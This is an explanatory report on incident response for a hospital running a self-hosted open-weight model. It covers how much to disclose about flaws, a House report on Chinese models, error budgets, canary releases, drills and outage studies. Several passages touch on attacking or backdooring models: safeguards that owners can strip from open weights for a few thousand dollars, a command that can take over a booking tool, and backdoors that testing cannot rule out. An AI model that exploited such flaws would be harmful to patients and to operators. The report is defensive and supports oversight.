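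Keeping quiet protects those operators less than it seems to, because an attacker can download the same weights and look for weaknesses in private. People who only want harmful text from their own copy don't need the hospital's discovery, because they can remove the safeguards themselves. The House report estimates that doing this to one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Operators can block a known attack within hours without a new model, but only if somebody tells them about it.

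How much the hospital publishes should depend on who could use the information. An attacker gains little from knowing that a model gets methotrexate wrong, so the hospital should publish that fault in full, including the test questions. But an attacker could use a command that takes over a booking tool against other operators' systems. For that flaw, the hospital should name the affected weights, describe the effect and recommend a control that blocks it, such as a gate that checks every booking. It can reserve the exact wording for the publisher and for operators who show that they run the model. Other operators then can't test for the flaw, but the gate will still protect them.

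### The House report on Chinese models

The difficulty of tracing copies is also central to the House report, published on November 20, 2026 by the Republican committee chairs Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The report covers American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as examples. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the infrastructure of US-based providers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One Airbnb assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, four times the hospital's volume. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so they presumably can't demand the developer's help in an incident.

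*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairs' warning that once these models take root, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The foreword bases this on hardware, where Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in American networks. The foreword estimates that replacing AI models "can take months of work", but that copies will be far harder to trace than equipment. An operator that knows where its copies are could probably replace them in weeks or months, though finding every renamed copy in an entire economy could well take years.

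There is a reasonable case for using the models. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairs acknowledge that these models can be competitive, cheaper and easier to customize. According to their report, no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. US companies were free to use them as of July 2026, according to a CNBC article quoted on Slashdot. The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect, because a downloaded model runs without its developer. The foreword mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, but that wouldn't stop operators from running copies they already hold.

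The report's stronger argument is that a model's behavior may differ in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. But an operator can't rule out a backdoor by testing, whichever country the weights come from, and an American publisher normally owes the hospital no support either. A model's origin may affect how likely a backdoor is, and so how early investigators should look for one.

One group of the report's recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". For the hospital, that means listing every model copy and adapter it runs, including those inside purchased software, with the original publisher and base model of each. Staff could then find out within an hour whether a new warning or a future ban affects them.

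## What carries over from software incident response

Software engineers have spent decades learning to handle failures, and an operator with no vendor can save a lot of work by borrowing their methods. Some work unchanged for a self-hosted model, but others fail because the model doesn't behave like ordinary software.

### Five premises of the classical method

Classical incident response rests on five premises. Microsoft describes it in terms close to the first three. All five are imperfect even for ordinary software, especially software that runs on many machines at once.

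| Premise | For a self-hosted model | Where ordinary distributed software breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can reproduce the failure | Weakened: staff can replay the recorded tokens, but a fresh run may give a harmless reply | A fault that depends on the timing of two programs may appear once in thousands of runs |
| Engineers can locate the cause | Weakened: a swap test can point to the adapter, but not to a faulty line | Two services can each work as designed and still fail together |
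| Replaying the failure verifies the fix | False: one clean reply is almost no evidence | A timing fault can stay away for a day after a useless patch |
| A clean earlier state exists | Weakened: true for faults from the operator's recent changes, false for faults in the published weights | An old bug may be in every saved version |
| Normal operation is clearly distinct from failure | False: a model within its limit still writes about two harmful replies a day | A disk can become very slow without ever reporting an error |

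The third premise is the most dangerous to keep out of habit. If the methotrexate fault affects 1 in 100 replies, a single replay will look clean 99% of the time even if the patch did nothing.

Engineers call the problem in the last row a "grey failure", meaning that a component neither fully works nor fully fails. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that AI makes such failures normal. A firm that measures only whether a service responded will miss many AI failures. The paper is about financial firms, whose AI systems fall under the same EU rules on testing and incident reporting as their other technology.

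Practices that don't depend on any of the five premises should transfer unchanged. For instance, a team can choose who is in charge whether or not a failure repeats. Practices that rely on replaying a failure, or on a clear line between working and broken, have to use statistics instead.

### Microsoft's case for keeping the fundamentals

In a post on its security blog, Microsoft reaches a similar conclusion from its own experience. It names four principles that transfer directly:

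- One person is clearly in command, and needn't be the best technical expert.
- Staff stop the harm first and investigate in parallel.
- Anyone can escalate early without fear of punishment.
- Communication covers what the team knows, what it suspects and what it is doing.

Escalating early is right when a nurse is worried, because a delay can do much more harm than an unnecessary alarm. The same reasoning doesn't hold for every automatic flag, since the hospital's guard model raises about 200 false alarms a day. Communicating plainly is also harder than after a data breach, when a company can often list the affected records. The hospital may have to tell patients that some replies were wrong before it knows which ones.

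Microsoft doesn't expect a team to find the cause before it starts repairs. Its fast and slow repairs, described earlier, might look like this for the methotrexate fault:

| Stage | Aim | The methotrexate fault |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Reduce active harm | Hold back every reply about doses and phone the patient |
| First 24 hours | Extend the protection to related cases, with automated searches | Search the logs for other drugs that patients take once a week, such as alendronate for weak bones |
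| Days or weeks | Fix the source | Train and test a new adapter |

Under Microsoft's guidance, a team should also be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. The hospital should aim for less, because its model writes about 1,300 replies in a daytime hour and a receptionist can suspend the booking tool in a few minutes.

Microsoft also wants response plans to protect the responders. Reading harmful or distressing text for days affects people differently than studying malware does, and tired people make worse judgments. The hospital's nurses would be reading messages about suicide and addiction, so they need shifts and breaks. Microsoft acknowledges that these protections reduce the team's capacity.

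### Extending the standard phases

CoSAI and Japan's AI Safety Institute both start from the US standard for incident response, NIST SP 800-61. The institute describes its proposal as an overlay that doesn't replace existing frameworks. The proposal links observability to NIST's detection and analysis phase, and controllability to containment, eradication and recovery. CoSAI also keeps the NIST phases and adds AI-specific tasks to them, such as deciding who may put new weights into service and testing a restored model for bias.

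The standard's current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaces the "previous" four-stage cycle with the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework. The institute's description, which attributes the old cycle to this edition, is out of date. That cycle dates from a time when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition advises teams to share lessons as soon as they find them.

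This correction matters for a stochastic system. The hospital watches its methotrexate repair for at least 75 days, and under the old cycle it might have waited until that period ended to tell its partner clinics what it had learned. The current edition also leaves out detailed procedures because they change too quickly for a fixed document, so an operator has to take them from guides such as CoSAI's or write its own.

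### Where the views really differ

Xiao and colleagues, who built the AIR system for agents that repair their own mistakes, sound more skeptical. They give three reasons why traditional incident response is difficult to transfer directly to AI agents:

1. Whether an action is harmful often depends on intent and context. Booking in someone else's name is wrong for a neighbor but may be right for a parent.
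2. Agents keep making new plans, so they fail in ways that no fixed rule anticipated.
3. Small side effects build up over many tool calls, which makes containment and recovery harder.

These are good reasons to doubt fixed rules, but not the phases. AIR itself detects, contains, recovers and eradicates, in that order. The objections also apply more to the hospital's booking tool than to its draft replies, which have no effect until a patient reads them.

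The sources differ most on who should make decisions. Microsoft uses AI to summarize discussions so that responders can spend their time deciding. CoSAI asks for a balance between automated detection and human oversight, and holds a human commander accountable. The AI Safety Institute wants systems that work out causes and limit damage by themselves. In one scenario, software finds mislabeled training data and restores the model before any person steps in. AIR also leaves the repair to the agent.

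The institute's scenario is invented, and AIR's tests used a much stronger model than the hospital's, so there is little evidence for automating these decisions. Automation is safest where a mistake is easy to reverse. The hospital can let a program suspend the booking tool, but a person should decide when to switch it back on.

They also disagree about causes. The institute hopes that better visibility will let staff trace a failure to its origin, while Microsoft expects some investigations to end with a list of contributing factors. An operator that holds the weights and full logs can get closer to the origin than a company that rents a model. It should still plan for finding only contributing factors, because patients can't wait for a complete explanation.

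### Error budgets

In site reliability engineering, teams that run large online services set a target such as 99.9% successful requests. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. When failures use it up, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability. CoSAI recommends adding safety and fairness measures to such targets. For the hospital, the error budget becomes a tolerated rate of harmful replies. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow 60 harmful replies in 30 days.

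Harmful replies vary in severity, so they can't be counted interchangeably like minutes of downtime. Each of the hospital's severity limits therefore becomes a separate budget, and the budget for potentially fatal advice is zero.

Harm is also harder to count than downtime. A nurse who reads 200 random replies a day reads 6,000 in 30 days. If the model produces harmful replies at exactly the allowed rate, she has a 55% chance of finding none, and at twice that rate she still has a 30% chance. The hospital therefore has to estimate the number of harmful replies from several sources, including guard-model alarms, complaints and a sample weighted toward risky topics.

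Even with perfect counting, the number of harmful replies would vary by chance. A model exactly at its limit would exceed 60 in nearly half of all 30-day periods, so a freeze at 61 would often be needless. A freeze at 75 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, but a slightly worse model could run for months without triggering it.

Software teams may treat an unused error budget as permission to take risks with new releases. A hospital shouldn't, because its budget consists of harm to patients. It still has reason to set one, though critics could object to budgeting for any harm at all. Every alternative to the model has its own error rate, including a tired nurse on the phone, and a hospital that claims to tolerate no errors has no figure for judging when things are getting worse.

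### A canary release for the hospital

The staged release recommended earlier for a repair is what reliability engineers call a canary release. They usually also compare the new version's failures with the old version's. The method works well for common failures but less well for harmful replies, which are rare.

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a new version that doubles the harmful rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000. Over n replies, the expected counts are

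unchanged version: n / 10,000

doubled rate: 2n / 10,000

With n = 90,000, these are 9 and 18. The hospital could reject the release if at least 15 replies are harmful. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution,

P(15 or more, when the average is 9) ≈ 4%

P(15 or more, when the average is 18) ≈ 79%

So the rule seldom rejects an unchanged version and detects a doubling about four times in five. The table shows how long it takes to collect 90,000 replies, assuming that staff recognize every harmful one. The last row is a shadow run, in which the new version answers a copy of every message but sends nothing.

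| Share of messages the new version answers | Time to 90,000 replies | Extra harmful replies sent if the rate doubles | Harmful replies sent on day one if 1 in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 days | 9 | 2 |
| 10% | 45 days | 9 | 20 |
| 50% | 9 days | 9 | 100 |
| 100%, as a shadow run | 4.5 days | 0 | 0 |

As the third column shows, a smaller canary doesn't reduce the harm done before the test detects a doubling. The test needs the same number of replies whatever the share, so a smaller canary only spreads that harm over a longer time. A small canary does protect patients from a serious fault, as the last column shows, because staff can notice it on the first day. For an ordinary program whose requests fail 1% of the time, detecting a doubling takes only about 900 requests, or about 11 hours at a 10% share.

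The shadow run is the better choice for rare failures. If the guard model catches 90% of harmful replies, the hospital needs 100,000 replies, or five days of traffic. Staff would spend about 17 hours reading the roughly 1,000 false alarms. But a shadow run doubles the load on the servers and requires a dummy booking tool. It also can't test whole conversations, because each patient's next message responds to the old version's reply. The hospital should therefore follow it with a small canary.

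More traffic won't help if the evaluator is biased. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated agents that decide whether to adopt updates to themselves. When the evaluator was strongly overoptimistic, a naive rule led to harm in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, and raising the sample size from 5,000 to 80,000 made no difference.

### Reviews without blame

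In a blameless review after an outage, staff examine how the system let a mistake cause harm rather than whom to punish, so people are more willing to describe what they did. CoSAI advises holding the review within one to two weeks of resolution, writing a timeline, and giving every follow-up task an owner and a deadline. It is hard to say when a fault that may return at a low rate has been resolved, so the hospital could hold its review two weeks after service resumes and meet again when the watch period ends.

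The review must also cover choices that no software team would think of as mistakes. For the methotrexate fault, the hospital would ask:

- Why did it use a 9-billion-parameter model for questions about doses?
- Who checked the adapter's training examples, and what did they check for?
- Did anyone test the model with reasoning off before switching it off?
- Why did nobody compare the new adapter with January's on questions about drugs?

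Blaming the model is as unhelpful as blaming an engineer. If a hospital sends a patient a bad reply written by its model, "the model hallucinated" describes the reply but doesn't explain why the hospital sent it.

### Drills that include losing the model

Reliability teams practice for outages by switching off a server on purpose, and a hospital can practice for losing its model in the same way. Dehghantanha, writing about critical infrastructure, lists quarantine, preservation of evidence, and a reduced or manual fallback among the things a response must support. The kill-switch drill described earlier tests only whether the model stops, so a longer drill should test whether the hospital can manage without it for a full day, with nurses answering urgent messages and all other senders receiving the fixed reply.

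Staff should also practice rolling back to an earlier version of the model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure and lists what a recovery package may need besides the old configuration: tool versions, feature switches, routing settings, and the steps for converting stored memory. A hospital that saved only its weights might discover during a drill that the model it restored from January can't read memory notes saved in March.

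CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, along with hands-on drills that measure response times. Microsoft asks for at least one exercise a year with an AI-specific scenario, such as an unclear cause or a large volume of harmful outputs. Neither offers evidence for the frequency it recommends. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current response practices as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for playbooks validated in operation. Until such playbooks exist, an operator's own drills are its best evidence that its plan works.

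### Are machine-learning outages ordinary software faults?

Early studies suggested that most failures of AI systems were ordinary software faults, so classical incident response would cover much of what was needed. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined a decade of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with running software on many machines. McGlohon (2021) gave typical examples: poorly checked releases, overload, and unexpected interactions between systems. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, found that engineers were already borrowing from software practice by using on-call rotations, model rollbacks and rule-based guardrails.

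That was before generative models were widely used, but newer studies suggest the same. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025. The study closest to self-hosting is *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models reported to the developers.

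| Study | Causes |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Infrastructure 27%, configuration 25%, code 22%, customers' usage 14%, operating errors 13% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Inference engine 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% |
| Yu and colleagues | Environment 46%, user configuration 25%, software defects 14%, data and number formats 12%, unknown 3% |

Yu and colleagues also traced the causes of wrong outputs, which made up 239 of the 705 failures. Incompatible software and other environment problems caused 29% of them, wrong settings 29%, and software defects 26%. Faults in the tokenizer and text processing alone accounted for 17% of wrong outputs but only about 2% of crashes. If the hospital's model starts producing garbled or endless replies, staff should therefore check the tokenizer and chat template early.

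A complaint about a model's character can have an ordinary cause. The bug in Anthropic's coding tool that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning made the model seem forgetful and repetitive, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that this bug and the two other changes from that spring affected different users at different times, so the symptoms looked unrelated.

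These studies don't show that harmful replies usually come from ordinary faults. None of the three newer ones has a main category for bad behavior that a model learned in training, so they were unlikely to find much of it. Yu and colleagues collected reports by searching for words such as "error" and "crash", which a patient given a plausible but wrong dose would not have used. The 156 incidents in Ranganathan and colleagues' study were mostly failures that a server could report, and automatic monitors found 74% of them.

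Chen and colleagues found that AI incidents are harder to handle. People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services, and the AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which probably explains part of the difference. But Underwood had already warned in *ML Outage Fable* (2021) that model quality is hard to monitor and that the public is often first to notice a problem.

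Staff should check hashes, settings and recent software changes first, because these checks are quick and often find the fault. Rolling back can help even before anyone knows the cause. In Chen and colleagues' data, engineers resolved 15.2% of incidents that way and only 7.6% by changing code, although code bugs had caused 21.5%. If the software looks sound, staff should move on to swap tests rather than assume the complaint was mistaken. Software tests can also miss faults. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of two popular packages for running models, which found that most bugs had escaped the existing tests.

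### What a small organization can afford

A small clinic may not have an incident commander, statistician or night shift to carry out these practices. The AI Safety Institute cites a 2024 Japanese survey in which few small and medium-sized companies had prepared for security incidents of any kind. Microsoft acknowledges that teams with immature incident management may be unable to sustain its staged repairs.

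Suppose one of the hospital's partner clinics runs its own copy of the model for 200 replies a day, with one part-time engineer. The least costly set of measures that still protects patients would be:

| Measure | Cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| A member of staff reads every draft before it goes out, and the model has no tools | 3 hours 20 minutes a day, at a minute each | Mistakes that sound right to the reader |
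| A named person and a deputy may stop the model | A one-page note | Incidents that need expert help |
| Full logs, plus a hashed copy of the approved configuration on a second disk | A day's work and two disks | Faults in the published weights |
| An off switch and a fixed message with phone numbers | An afternoon, and two tests a year | Messages that pile up during an outage |
| Thirty saved test questions, which staff run before any change | Half a day with a pharmacist, then about an hour per change | Small changes and rare failures |

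Writing 200 replies by hand at three minutes each would take ten hours, so the clinic saves more than six hours a day even after time spent reading every draft. It also needs nobody on call at night, because no reply goes out unread. The hospital has far too many drafts to read them all.

Nelson and colleagues note that incident handlers can work under contract or be available when needed, for example from a parent organization or a business partner. The hospital group could provide handlers for its partner clinics. The clinic should arrange this in advance and agree on who may read patients' messages.

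Measuring rare harm is still impractical for the clinic. At 200 replies a day, it would need 150 days to collect the 30,000 clean replies that would support a claim that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000, and 450 days to run the hospital's canary test. If its configuration hashes match the hospital's, it can use the hospital's figures as a guide, but only for similar patients and questions. If the clinic can't spare anyone to read the drafts, it shouldn't let the model answer patients.
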